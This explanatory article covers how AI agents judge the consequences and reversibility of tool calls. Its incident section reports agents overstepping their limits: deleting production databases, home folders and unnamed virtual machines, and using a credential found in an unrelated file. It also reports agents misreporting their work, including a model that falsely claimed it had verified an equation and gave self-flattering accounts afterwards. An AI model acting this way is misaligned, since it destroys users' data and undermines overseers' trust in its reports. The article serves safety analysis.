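# Consequence and stakes awareness in AI agents

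## What it means for an agent to know what is at stake

Consequence and stakes awareness is an AI agent's ability to work out, before it acts, what an action will change, whether anyone can reverse the change, and how much the loss would matter if the action were wrong. It is a topic in AI safety that borrows heavily from database administration and risk management. It became a practical concern once companies let language models delete files, alter databases and run servers. Some of these agents have destroyed valuable things that they treated as disposable. One deleted the live database of the software firm PocketOS in about nine seconds, as Leib reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026).

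An agent knows what is at stake, in a practical sense, when it has the relevant facts and its next action depends on them. An agent that would send the same command whether a disk held scratch data or medical records does not know what is at stake, even if it can describe the difference well. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) treats "planning" in the same way, using the word for outputs that people would associate with planning in a human and making no claim about the underlying mechanism.

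### Agents and tool calls

No single definition of an agent is generally agreed. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied how people use agents in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and defined an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual parts of an agent: the model itself, which reasons and plans; modules that take in text, images and the results of earlier actions; modules that act; and a memory. Many agents work in a loop in which the model writes a plan, takes an action, reads the result and plans again.

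An agent takes each action through a tool call. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes this as a structured request, generated by the model, to run a named function with specific parameters, such as the path of a folder. Ordinary software, not the model, reads the request, carries it out and returns the result. Any judgement about consequences has to happen before that software runs.

An agent's mistakes can be harder to undo than a chatbot's. Li and colleagues point out that a developer can filter a harmful sentence, but nobody can "unfilter" a deleted file or a sent email. They go too far, though, in calling agents' actions irreversible in general. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude assigned the labels by looking at single calls without the rest of the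 session. At that rate, a job of 300 calls would contain two or three irreversible ones, though such calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work. An agent that never paused before acting would therefore do no lasting damage nearly all the time, which is part of what makes the problem awkward.

### One command, two targets

On Linux and Mac computers, the command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything inside it, normally without asking for confirmation. Running it on a folder of temporary build files frees some disk space, and the build program recreates the files the next time it runs. The same command run on a live database's folder can delete every order and invoice a company holds. The two commands differ by a few characters in the folder path, and both normally finish without printing anything.

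The same tool call can have different stakes depending on its target, the resource it actually affects. This may not be the resource the agent has in mind. For example, a folder may be a link to another location, or customers may have started using a server called "test". Software teams commonly keep a live system that people depend on, called production, and a copy for testing, called staging. The copy has to resemble the live system to be useful for testing, which also makes the two easy to confuse.

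A destructive action deletes, overwrites or disables something that already exists, whether or not anyone minds. Both `rm` commands are destructive by this definition, and so is saving a new draft over an old one.

### Severity, reversibility and stakes

Severity is how bad the outcome of an action would be if it happened. Reversibility is whether the earlier state can be restored, who can restore it, and what that would take. Some published scales don't separate the two. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an account of its programming agent, Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible, company-wide harm such as leaking all of a firm's source code scored 10. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also counts reversibility as part of severity.

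Combining severity and reversibility is reasonable when the aim is a single ranking of harms, but it obscures the difference between them for an agent deciding what to do next. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) keeps them separate because an effect that someone can later reverse may still hurt people in the meantime. Suppose an agent stops the server behind an ambulance dispatch system. Ten minutes later, another tool call fully restores the server and its data, but a patient may have died while it was down.

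Irreversible actions with trivial consequences are much more common. For example, an agent might delete last week's debugging log when no copy exists and nobody will ever look for it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, notes that merely generating text may use up the user's time and money. The user can't get that time back, but almost nobody would want an agent to ask before using a second of it.

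Reversing an action also takes more than having a backup. For exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi require a full record of the earlier state, an actor who can already write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. A public message fails the last condition once someone has read it, even if its author deletes it. Restoring a shared file from a saved copy can wipe out a colleague's later edits. Where exact restoration is impossible, compensation may still be possible, which means making up for the effect in another way, such as refunding a payment.

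How a deletion is requested can matter as much as what is deleted. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, the hosting company Railway used to delete a storage volume immediately when the request came through its API, while users who deleted one through its dashboard had 48 hours to undo it.

The stakes of a situation are how much could be lost, and by whom, if the agent takes the wrong action. Stakes differ from severity, which is how bad a particular outcome is, because they exist before the agent has chosen a command. For example, the stakes are high on a laptop that holds the only copy of a dissertation, even though most things an agent might do there, such as listing the files, would do no harm.

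Who could be harmed deserves as much attention as how much harm an action could do. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) treats this as a separate property called scope, which is whether an effect stays within the current user's own objects or reaches another party or shared state. Anthropic's constitution adds the number of people affected, their vulnerability and whether they consented. A user may knowingly accept a risk to their own files, but that consent does not cover their customers' records.

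Owiredu-Ashley also treats privilege separately, meaning whether an action gives somebody standing access or otherwise expands what they can do. Sharing a confidential folder with a stranger can be worse than most deletions, even though it deletes nothing. Harms of the same kind can also differ in severity. A privacy problem might be an unsent draft that the user can discard, or a disclosure to an outsider that no one can undo.

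### Authorisation and side effects

Authorisation is what the user has allowed, which can be narrower than what the agent's credentials permit. Similarly, a house-sitter may have a key to every room without having permission to take what is inside.

An authorised action can still be a mistake. A user may tell an agent to delete a folder, having forgotten that it contains the only copy of last year's accounts. The user and the agent may also understand the same permission differently. In Mergify's *The day my AI agent deleted 29 Git worktrees*, a programmer answered "go ahead", meaning that the agent should identify the stale working copies of his code. The agent force-deleted all the copies, including half-finished features. An action can also exceed the agent's authorisation without harming anyone, as when an agent corrects a typo in a file it had no instructions to touch. When Anthropic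 graded the severity of Claude Code's actions, it separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for each one, to distinguish requested harm from harm the agent caused with less direction.

A side effect is a change the task did not call for. OpenAI uses the term more broadly, to include spending money on tickets, sending emails, deleting files, expanding permissions and passing work to another agent, some of which the user may have wanted. The narrower meaning is more useful for spotting trouble. If an agent is asked to free disk space, deleting old logs is part of the task, but deleting logs that an auditor needs next month is a side effect of doing it carelessly.

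### Five questions before a tool call

An agent about to make a consequential call has five questions to answer, and they are easiest to take in this order:

1. What will the call change?
2. Can anyone undo the change, and who?
3. How much harm would it do?
4. How much does this resource matter, and to whom?
5. Should the agent act, ask or stop?

The third and fourth look alike but require different information. An agent can often learn from the system how far an action reaches, for example that deleting a disk would stop three services. Whether anyone cares about those services is a fact about people, and often nobody has written it down.

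Risk managers use a similar sequence. Reid and colleagues describe the phases of ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management: identifying what could happen, analyzing what can be measured about its impact and likelihood, and evaluating whether the risk is acceptable. They leave severity and acceptability out of their own guidance because both depend on the particular deployment. An agent about to send a tool call is already in a particular deployment, so it has to consider both. It also has to allow for uncertainty. Reid and colleagues treat risk as a combination of the probability of a failure and the severity of its consequences. The product of the two, the expected loss, is one way to approach the fifth question.

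An error near the top of the list invalidates everything below it. If an agent mistakes a live database for a test database, even a careful estimate of the harm from deletion will be wrong.

### The case of vol-7

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks the company's agent to reset the staging database so that testers can start the next morning with clean data. The agent has a cloud credential that lets it list, create and delete storage volumes, which are virtual disks that servers attach. It plans to delete the volume under the staging database, create an empty one and load the test data. When it lists the volumes, it finds one called vol-7. The name doesn't show which environment uses the volume, and the developer never mentioned it.

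The call would be `delete_volume("vol-7")` whether staging or production uses the volume. It is the first step of the job if staging uses the volume, but it deletes the shop's accounts and orders if production does.

At this point the agent can answer almost none of the five questions. The effect of the call depends on which server has the volume attached, which the agent could look up but has not. Reversing the deletion depends on whether somebody took a snapshot, a stored copy of the disk, and on who can restore it. The harm could be anything from nothing to the loss of the business. Authorisation also depends on the target. The developer allowed a reset of staging, but the credential permits deleting any volume, and the agent cannot tell whether this deletion falls within its instructions until it finds out what vol-7 is.

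The developer's request contains no information about vol-7, so an agent that assumes it is a staging volume because the job concerns staging is making an easy mistake. The agent can recognise the stakes without knowing what kind of volume vol-7 is. It has to notice that it doesn't know and that one of the possibilities is ruinous, and then check before it deletes anything.

### Recognising stakes and restricting access

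The company could have prevented the worst result without relying on the agent's judgement. If the credential had covered only staging, a request to delete a production volume would have failed, whatever the agent had concluded about vol-7. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its job needs. OpenAI applies the same idea to its models, asking for an agreed scope that sets which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. *Before the Tool Call* goes further and treats the gap between what agents can do and what they should do as a problem of authorisation rather than alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend). It compares today's agents to early multi-user computers that lacked access controls based on each user's role.

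For vol-7 as described, that diagnosis is correct, and a narrower credential is the better fix. The diagnosis fits less well when the work itself is dangerous. Suppose the agent maintains production storage by moving data onto larger disks and deleting the old ones. It needs permission to delete production volumes, and that permission covers both the disk it has just emptied and the disk still in use. The company can and should add a rule against deleting any volume attached to a server, but somebody has to foresee each such case. Waghmare and Sufi stress that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it.

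Sending every call to a person for approval does not solve the problem either. OpenAI considers this impractical for long tasks and warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, so the figure does not prove that users are careless. But someone who approves nearly everything has little reason to study the one prompt that names vol-7.

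An agent may misjudge what is at stake. Limits on its permissions still hold when it does, so good judgement is a poor reason to give an agent wider permissions than it needs. Anthropic describes training models to recognise and act on their own uncertainty as a complement to permission systems and human oversight. It found that 80% of the tool calls in its sample came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard.

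An agent that recognizes what is at stake can also spare people needless questions, which it could not do under a rule requiring approval for every action. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when a user asks for them, and should also avoid unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks. An agent that cannot tell a scratch folder from a live database cannot meet both requirements.

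## Where the judgement failed in recorded accidents

Several agents destroyed valuable data in 2026 after leaving at least one of the five questions unanswered. The evidence for these accidents varies. OpenAI described one that happened inside the company, and the customer and the hosting company both wrote about another. For most of the rest, the evidence is posts by people who lost files and news reports that repeated those posts.

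### PocketOS: deleting a volume without checking what used it

Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, described how his company, PocketOS, lost its live database on Friday 24 April. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, the deletion happened in four steps:

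1. The agent was doing a routine job in staging when it found that a credential did not match.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a way to do this and found an API token, a kind of password for programs, in a file that had nothing to do with the job. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions.
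4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which it identified only by an ID code. The volume held production data.

The volume's backups also disappeared from PocketOS's account, and the company had to use a three-month-old copy. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental offices that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing some newer customers whose accounts no longer existed.

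Railway confirmed the central facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway still had backups that its interface no longer displayed, and it recovered the database. Leib reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said this took about 30 minutes once they were in touch. Crane's original post, which had more than 6.8 million views by the end of April, therefore overstates what PocketOS finally lost, though not what happened to the rental firms that Saturday.

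The agent left the first question unanswered. Like the agent about to delete vol-7, it had a job in staging, an ID code, and nothing to connect the two. Its token gave access to everything in the account, so it could probably have checked which services used the volume. Staging and production may have shared the volume, as the agent's later explanation suggests. In that case, "this is a staging volume" was true but not a good enough answer, because the question covers everything that depends on the target.

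The agent also did not find out whether anyone could undo the deletion. Railway's documentation listed deletions through the API as permanent. An employee pointed this out in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, after a customer wrote that they had deleted the wrong volume on 13 April and lost their production data, apparently without help from an agent. PocketOS's recovery suggests that "permanent" was too strong, but only Railway's staff could restore the data, and no customer could count on them doing so.

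Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab listed tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but conceded that the creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. Either way, the agent used a token that nobody had given it for this job. Having to search unrelated files for a credential was a sign that the deletion went beyond what the user had allowed, and that should have settled the fifth question in favour of asking.

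### Three virtual machines the user had not named

At PocketOS, the agent seems to have been wrong about what the volume was. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the risks of a model family released in July, describes an accident during internal use at the company. The agent, the family's largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to find the right targets and then picked targets itself.

A user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software), which the card calls 1, 2 and 3. Sol looked for them by name in one namespace, a group of resources with unique names, and found none. It substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, then ended the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that this might have destroyed uncommitted work on machine 6, meaning changes not yet saved to the code's history.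 It stopped when the user objected.

Sol did not answer the fifth question here. A failed search is a good reason to ask, since the machines might have been in another namespace or somebody could already have deleted them. Neither possibility makes machine 5 a reasonable substitute. Sol also passed over evidence on the fourth question. Programs were running, which usually means that somebody is using the machine.

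OpenAI attributes this kind of behaviour to overeagerness and a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model treats an action as allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. Under that reading, a model with permission to delete three machines may also delete a fourth. People normally take such permission to cover only the three machines listed, even if those machines can't be found.

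The case is better documented than most, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent it and published it before users started to complain. Сизов (2026) pointed out in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* that the warning appeared about two weeks before Sol's release. But the account is a short summary by an automated monitor. It omits the commands and the machines' real names, so an outsider can't tell whether machines 5, 6 and 7 looked like plausible matches for the originals.

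### Deleting the home folder instead of a temporary one

Soon after the release, Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, reported that Sol had deleted nearly every file on his Mac. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) described the job as a cleanup task. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, investigated what he called a handful of reports and posted an explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced. He wrote that the deletions happened most often when the user had given Codex full access to the computer, without a sandbox (a restricted area that limits what a program can reach) or automatic review of risky actions. The model then tried to point the `$HOME` setting to a temporary folder and deleted the user's real home folder by mistake.

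`$HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that programs on a computer can read. It normally holds the path of the user's home folder, which contains their documents, photos and most of their settings. Programmers sometimes point it at an empty folder for a while so that a test can't touch their real files. Sottiaux's post does not list the exact commands, but a sequence like this one would produce the accident:

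```
export HOME=/tmp/test-home
run-tests
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

These lines delete the temporary folder if they run in the same shell, the program that interprets commands. However, many agents start a new shell for each tool call. If the last line runs in a new shell, the first line's change to `$HOME` no longer applies, and the same command deletes the home folder.

The agent got the first question wrong. It meant to delete a temporary folder after a test, which is permissible and good practice. An agent with excellent judgement about the value of family photos would have made the same mistake, because nothing in its plan involved them.

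Similar accidents have happened with other companies' models, in different ways. In late 2025, a user of Anthropic's Claude Code lost most of the files on a Mac to the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which Willison (2025) quoted from the log. The first three items are project folders, and the last is shorthand for the home folder. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes another case, from November 2025, in which Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named `~`. When it later tried to delete the folder with `rm -rf ~`, the shell replaced the tilde with the path of the user's home folder before the deletion began. Quotation marks around the tilde would have prevented this.

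According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Claude deleted a developer's 700-gigabyte home folder in August 2026 because of a collision between variables. The developer was testing protections against this kind of accident at the time.

In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* identified the cause. A junction is a Windows folder that leads to another folder elsewhere on the computer. A deletion program can either remove the link and leave the other folder alone, or follow the link and delete the other folder's contents. A person or an agent who looks only at the path sees an ordinary subfolder. The number of files and the time come from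 the affected user's side, so they deserve less confidence than the mechanism, which is well known.

### What OpenAI changed in August

Sottiaux said in July that deleting a home folder was not how OpenAI wanted the system to behave, even when a user had switched off the safeguards. According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, the company planned to revise the model's standing instructions, steer more users towards safer permission settings and add further protections. It also promised a full post-mortem.

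OpenAI made the changes in August. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), summarising a report by the news site The Decoder, listed two of them. Codex now verifies the target of any deletion command before running it, and OpenAI closed a route by which users could end up in full-access mode unintentionally. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* listed slightly different ones: OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, strengthened the automatic checks on high-risk deletions, and added training against destructive behaviour. Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree that the model's command is now checked before it runs.

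Such a check suits the `$HOME` accident well. Software can work out the real path that a command refers to and refuse to run the command if that path is a home folder. Neither account explains what the software compares the path with. If it uses a list of forbidden locations, it would protect the home folder but not a valuable folder on an external disk. Verifying targets would also have done little to protect the three virtual machines, because Sol's commands reached their intended targets and the user had never agreed to lose those machines.

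Vaughan argues that the sandbox was the answer all along, since none of the reported deletions happened with Codex's sandbox or approval settings in place. This is what we would expect if the sandbox works, but the evidence is limited because nobody has published how many people use each setting. If most people who give Codex large cleanup jobs also give it full access, most accidents would happen with full access even if the sandbox made no difference.

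### Bruno Lemos's production database

The third of the GPT-5.6 cases is the least well documented. In July the developer Bruno Lemos wrote that Sol had deleted his entire production database, and that no other model had ever done this to him. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) reports that Lemos had asked for a small set of basic test data to try out his application on his own computer. Sol produced the data without trouble. It then ran end-to-end tests, which exercise a whole application the way a user would, followed by cleanup operations that he had not requested. Vaughan reports that Sol ran "destructive integration tests" without being asked.

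Tests of this kind often create records, check that the application handles them correctly, and then empty the database so that the next test starts clean. That is harmless on a test database. It isn't clear from the public accounts how a job meant for Lemos's own computer reached the live database. The most likely explanation is that the project's settings contained the production database's address and password and the tests used them, but this is a guess.

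If the guess is right, the first question again went unanswered, because the agent did not check which database the cleanup would empty. It could have done so by reading one line of the settings. The second question was answered by luck, since Sol could not restore a backup by itself but Lemos had made one by hand an hour earlier.

OpenAI's explanation does not cover this case. Deleting a home folder would not normally empty a production database, so fixing the `$HOME` problem would not solve Lemos's problem. His claim is also the one that most needs to be called an allegation. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) treats the claims of Lemos and two other developers as allegations, and Сизов warned that a few people's posts are not statistically reliable evidence that the model alone was to blame. Lemos may still be right about what happened, since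 he was there and had no obvious reason to make it up. But someone who comes back to an empty database can be much surer that the data are gone than of which command removed them.

### Which questions agents miss

In most of these accidents the agent was mistaken about its target, so better judgement about harm would not have helped. The virtual machines are an exception, and so is a case from early 2026 that Docker describes. The investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, to organise his wife's desktop, and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. The agent could have worked out what the folder contained without any knowledge of shells or storage systems. It either did not look inside or did not treat the photos as something a family would miss, which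 would be a failure of the fourth question. Docker sells sandboxes for agents and has an interest in alarming stories, though it names the person concerned in this one.

Abdelwahab explains the PocketOS accident more broadly. He writes that agents have no real sense of how far damage can spread, while a person knows that production and staging mean different things even when an API treats them alike. But someone who knows the difference can still select the wrong volume. The customer who deleted the wrong Railway volume on 13 April presumably knew it. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, also argued that if one volume served both environments in the PocketOS case, a person could easily have deleted it.

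Assigning each accident to a single question is also partly a matter of choice. PocketOS's agent failed to identify its target, but it would have done no damage if it had asked before making a deletion that nobody had requested. An agent designer could fairly call that a failure of the fifth question and fix it there, since the earliest failure is not always the easiest to fix.

Crane says that both Cursor's rules and his own project's rules failed. The rule that the agent later cited prohibited destructive *git* commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover the deletion, although its spirit plainly did. Sol habitually treats whatever is not clearly prohibited as permitted, so it would treat every gap like this as permission.

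### Why a confession is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, had not read Railway's documentation, and had broken every principle it was given. Crane presented this as the agent "on the record, in writing", and many headlines presented it the same way.

Some statements in the reply describe what the agent did, such as whether it opened the documentation. A log of its tool calls can confirm or refute these. Other statements, such as "I guessed", explain why the agent did it. A language model generates such an explanation to fit the text of the session so far, including the disaster and an unhappy user's question, rather than looking up a stored motive. A confession fits that text very well, but it would fit about equally well if the real cause had been something else, such as a misleading line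 in a configuration file.

The wording supports the same conclusion. The reply opens by quoting an instruction never to guess, says that guessing was the mistake, and then cites the rule about git commands. A model asked to explain a failure tends to cite the rules in its context, whether or not they affected what happened. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised treating the details with caution because the chatbot had reported some of them itself.

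Models can also be wrong about their own work when nobody is upset with them. In another case from the system card, Sol updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it had done neither. When a user challenged the claim, Sol found that its script had only assigned the expected answer. Sol's account to Shumer was more flattering to itself than Claude's account to Crane. According to 鹭羽, Sol called the episode a serious data-loss accident and added that it had noticed in time and stopped the process, although a large number of files were already gone.

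In the Claude Code case with the stray `~/`, Claude also wrote its explanation after the fact, but it pointed to a command in the user's log. Anyone who knows the shell can read that command and see that it deletes the home folder, without having to rely on Claude's account. The log shows only how the files disappeared, and it remains unknown why the model added `~/` to the list.

Text that a model wrote before an action is better evidence of its reasoning than text it wrote afterwards. Many models write out their reasoning as they decide what to do, which is called a chain of thought, and OpenAI's monitor judges misbehaviour partly by reading it. If PocketOS's agent wrote before the deletion that the volume belonged to staging, that would be much stronger evidence that it was guessing than its later confession is. Crane's post includes the command and the confession but not the reasoning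 before the command.

### What incident counts can show

One well-documented accident is enough to refute the claim that an agent would never delete the wrong machine, and several together can show that a problem isn't limited to one product. Between late 2025 and September 2026, Claude and GPT-5.6 both deleted the wrong folders, in cases caused by a stray character, an unquoted tilde, a reused variable and a link between folders. A company that fixed only the cause it had read about would still be exposed to the other three.

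The collections can't show how often agents cause accidents, because they have no denominator, such as the number of jobs or deletion commands that agents ran over the same period. Suppose users report 20 accidents with one model and five with another. If the first model did ten times as much work, its reported accident rate is less than half that of the second. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reported that Sottiaux called the `$HOME` deletions extremely rare. He may well be right, but that description doesn't give a rate.

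The count of reported accidents is also unreliable. People are more likely to post about an agent that erased a company's database than about one that erased a folder they could restore in a minute, and their posts are more likely to be noticed if they have a large audience. Publicity then brings in more reports. After Shumer's post spread, Reddit users began collecting similar stories and urging others to check their own machines. A rise in reports that week might reflect more accidents, more attention, or the release of a popular model.

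The number of recorded accidents also depends on what is treated as one incident. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), in the OECD's incident monitor, covers the losses of multiple developers in a single entry, with a summary written by an AI system. A collection built from individual complaints would count each developer separately. Early entries can also go out of date. An entry on PocketOS written on 25 April would have recorded a permanent loss of three months' data, but the data were restored within days.

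The security firm Cyera counted 188 cases, but it sells protection and so has a commercial reason to count generously. Its figure is best read as a sign that there are many reports to collect. Individual complaints also call for caution. By November, the user lasertiger had filed *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* on Codex's public issue tracker, alleging that a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, had wrecked a server it was supposed to restart, at a cost of more than $10,000. If the allegation is accurate, agents were still doing serious damage after the August changes, but a single report can't show whether they were doing so less often. OpenAI's simulated deployments come closer to showing that, because they run an old and a new model from the same starting points.

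## Predict what an action will change

Before making a tool call, an agent can identify the call's exact target, ask for a preview, read a description of the tool, or imagine the result. Each method misses something different. This section starts with identifying the target because most of the accidents in the last section began with a mistake about it.

### Resolving the target

The shell often changes an agent's command before running it. Before `rm` starts, the shell expands shorthand such as `~` and `$HOME` and replaces `*` with the names of files in the current folder. To resolve the target, the agent can first have the shell print the expanded arguments, in the same session that would run the deletion, and read the result. This one harmless command would probably have exposed the mistake in the `$HOME` deletions.

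Predicting a shell's substitutions from memory is less reliable, because shells differ. *The blast radius principle* (2026), a guide to checking the commands that coding assistants propose, gives the argument `--output-dir=~/projects/site/content` as an example. Bash does not expand the tilde in that argument, but zsh does if the user has turned on a particular option.

Links complicate matters further. The guide includes a small test with these files:

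```
trusted/victim
trusted/escape     (a link to outside/branch)
outside/victim
```

Suppose an agent is about to delete `trusted/escape/../victim`, where `escape` is a link to `outside/branch` and `..` means "go up one folder". A program that simplifies the path as text cancels `escape` against `..` and gets `trusted/victim`. The operating system instead follows the link to `outside/branch`, goes up to `outside`, and reaches `outside/victim`. A safety check that simplifies the path first will approve deleting one file while the command deletes another. An earlier version of the guide's checking program made this mistake. The current version rejects any path containing `..` and uses the file system to resolve all other paths.

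Outside the file system, what a name refers to depends on the connection. `DROP DATABASE shop` deletes the database called "shop" on whichever server the session is connected to, and the command doesn't identify that server. An agent can query the server's address before sending the command. Agents need to take the same care with namespaces, as GPT-5.6 Sol's failed search for three virtual machines showed.

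The agent also has to look for everything that depends on the target, which is harder to find than what the target refers to. Although a link records its destination, a folder keeps no list of the links that point to it. A cloud provider can usually report which servers have a volume attached, but not that a script attaches the volume every Sunday night to run the payroll. Searching configuration files may turn up the script if it is stored where the agent can read it.

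A path can resolve correctly and still lead to the wrong target. In the guide's test, a folder named `valuable` is inside the permitted project, so it correctly passes the path check. A separate check then rejects it because the user authorised a different folder, `child`. The target may also change after the path check, for example if another program replaces a folder with a link. If the agent checks immediately before it acts, there is less time for this to happen, but a path check alone can't rule it out.

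### Dry runs and previews

A dry run makes a program report what it would do without doing it. `git clean -fdx` deletes every file that Git is not tracking, including ignored files, which often hold passwords and local settings. Adding `n` to the options lists those files instead. Before deleting database rows that match a condition, the agent can count them.

The agent has to know that the option really is a dry run. In Git, `-n` means a dry run for `clean` and `push`, but `git commit -n` makes the commit and skips some of the checks that normally run first.

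A preview also lists only the changes the program itself would make. For example, a database can have a rule that deleting a customer also deletes the customer's orders, so a count of matching customers would return 1 even if the deletion would remove 400 orders as well. An agent could see that the orders would be deleted by running the deletion inside a transaction, checking the tables and then cancelling the transaction. But this test would not show that a separate program reads the orders table every night and sends the warehouse a list of parcels to pack.

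In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) give the example of an agent that has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed. The agent notices that it has overspent and cancels the hotel, but the airline will not refund the flight. A preview of either booking alone would have shown an affordable price, so the agent needed both quotes before it made either booking.

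They call for tools to offer this kind of preview, either as a quote that changes nothing or as a temporary hold that expires. Some actions cannot be previewed in either way. For example, an agent negotiating for its user cannot find out how the other side will respond to an offer without making it.

A preview cannot show how outsiders will react. In another of their examples, a supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws. The agent could have previewed the offer's wording and recipient, but not what the supplier would do next. They conclude that the only dependable control is over whether and when outsiders see the offer.

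### Tool contracts

A tool's schema gives its name and the arguments it accepts. A tool contract adds what must be true before a call, called its preconditions, and what the call changes, called its effects. The idea goes back to STRIPS, a planning system from 1971. A simple contract for deleting a storage volume might look like this:

```
delete_volume(id)
  requires:  the volume exists; no server has it attached
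  changes:   volume:{id}
  effect:    destructive
  repeating: leaves the same result
```

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office and a simulated shop and labeled each tool in them by its effect. A "pure" tool only computes something from its arguments, such as the date of next Friday. A "read" tool looks at stored data. A "write" tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a "destructive" tool makes one that nobody can undo. They classify tools by consequence, so sending an email is destructive even though it only adds a message to a mailbox. Each tool also has a footprint, a pattern naming the resources it reads and writes, such as `event:{event_id}` for a tool that moves a calendar event.

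The declarations let a program judge an agent's conduct without help from a person or another model. The program replays the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the data and checks that the user confirmed every destructive call, that the agent read each resource before changing it, and that it never repeated a write when the second one would have a further effect. To succeed at a task, an agent had to reach the right result without failing any of these checks or changing anything unrelated.

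Kovalenko and Redchych then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on correct examples from the office. Its success rate rose from 53% to 99% on new tasks of the same kinds, and from 52% to 81% on a harder set that included unfamiliar kinds. In the shop, whose tools were not in the training examples, its success rate rose from 74% to 83%.

Safety carried over less well than success. Over 547 shop tasks, the untrained model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 7 times, and the trained model did so 24 times. This is probably because the declarations were available only to the checking program, so the model could learn to ask before `delete_event` without learning to ask before destructive calls in general. When the researchers wrote the effects into the tool descriptions and varied the tool names during training, the trained model's count fell to 19, but the drop was not statistically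 significant.

A perfect contract would not have fixed one of the errors. Some tasks involved two events with the same title, which the agent had to tell apart by date, and one trained version deleted the wrong event in 12 of 29 cases. The deletion tool is destructive whichever event the agent picks, and its footprint, `event:{event_id}`, correctly identifies that event. Similarly, an agent could learn from the contract for `delete_volume` that the call changes `volume:vol-7`, but not what vol-7 is.

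In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had language models infer contracts for 100 invented calendar, email and file tools. Each contract listed what the tool requires, what it produces, its risk level and, optionally, its cost. The models' evidence ranged from the tool's name alone to its documentation plus traces, which record the data before and after a call.

Models were good at inferring what a tool needs from its documentation but missed some of what it does. For example, several inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, when the next tool needed one specific event's identifier. When the contracts were used to choose which tool to show an agent at each of 283 steps, those that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation led to the right tool 84.1% of the time, and those that used traces always did. In full tasks, agents that saw only the tool selected by learned contracts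 succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 77.5% for agents that saw all 100 tools.

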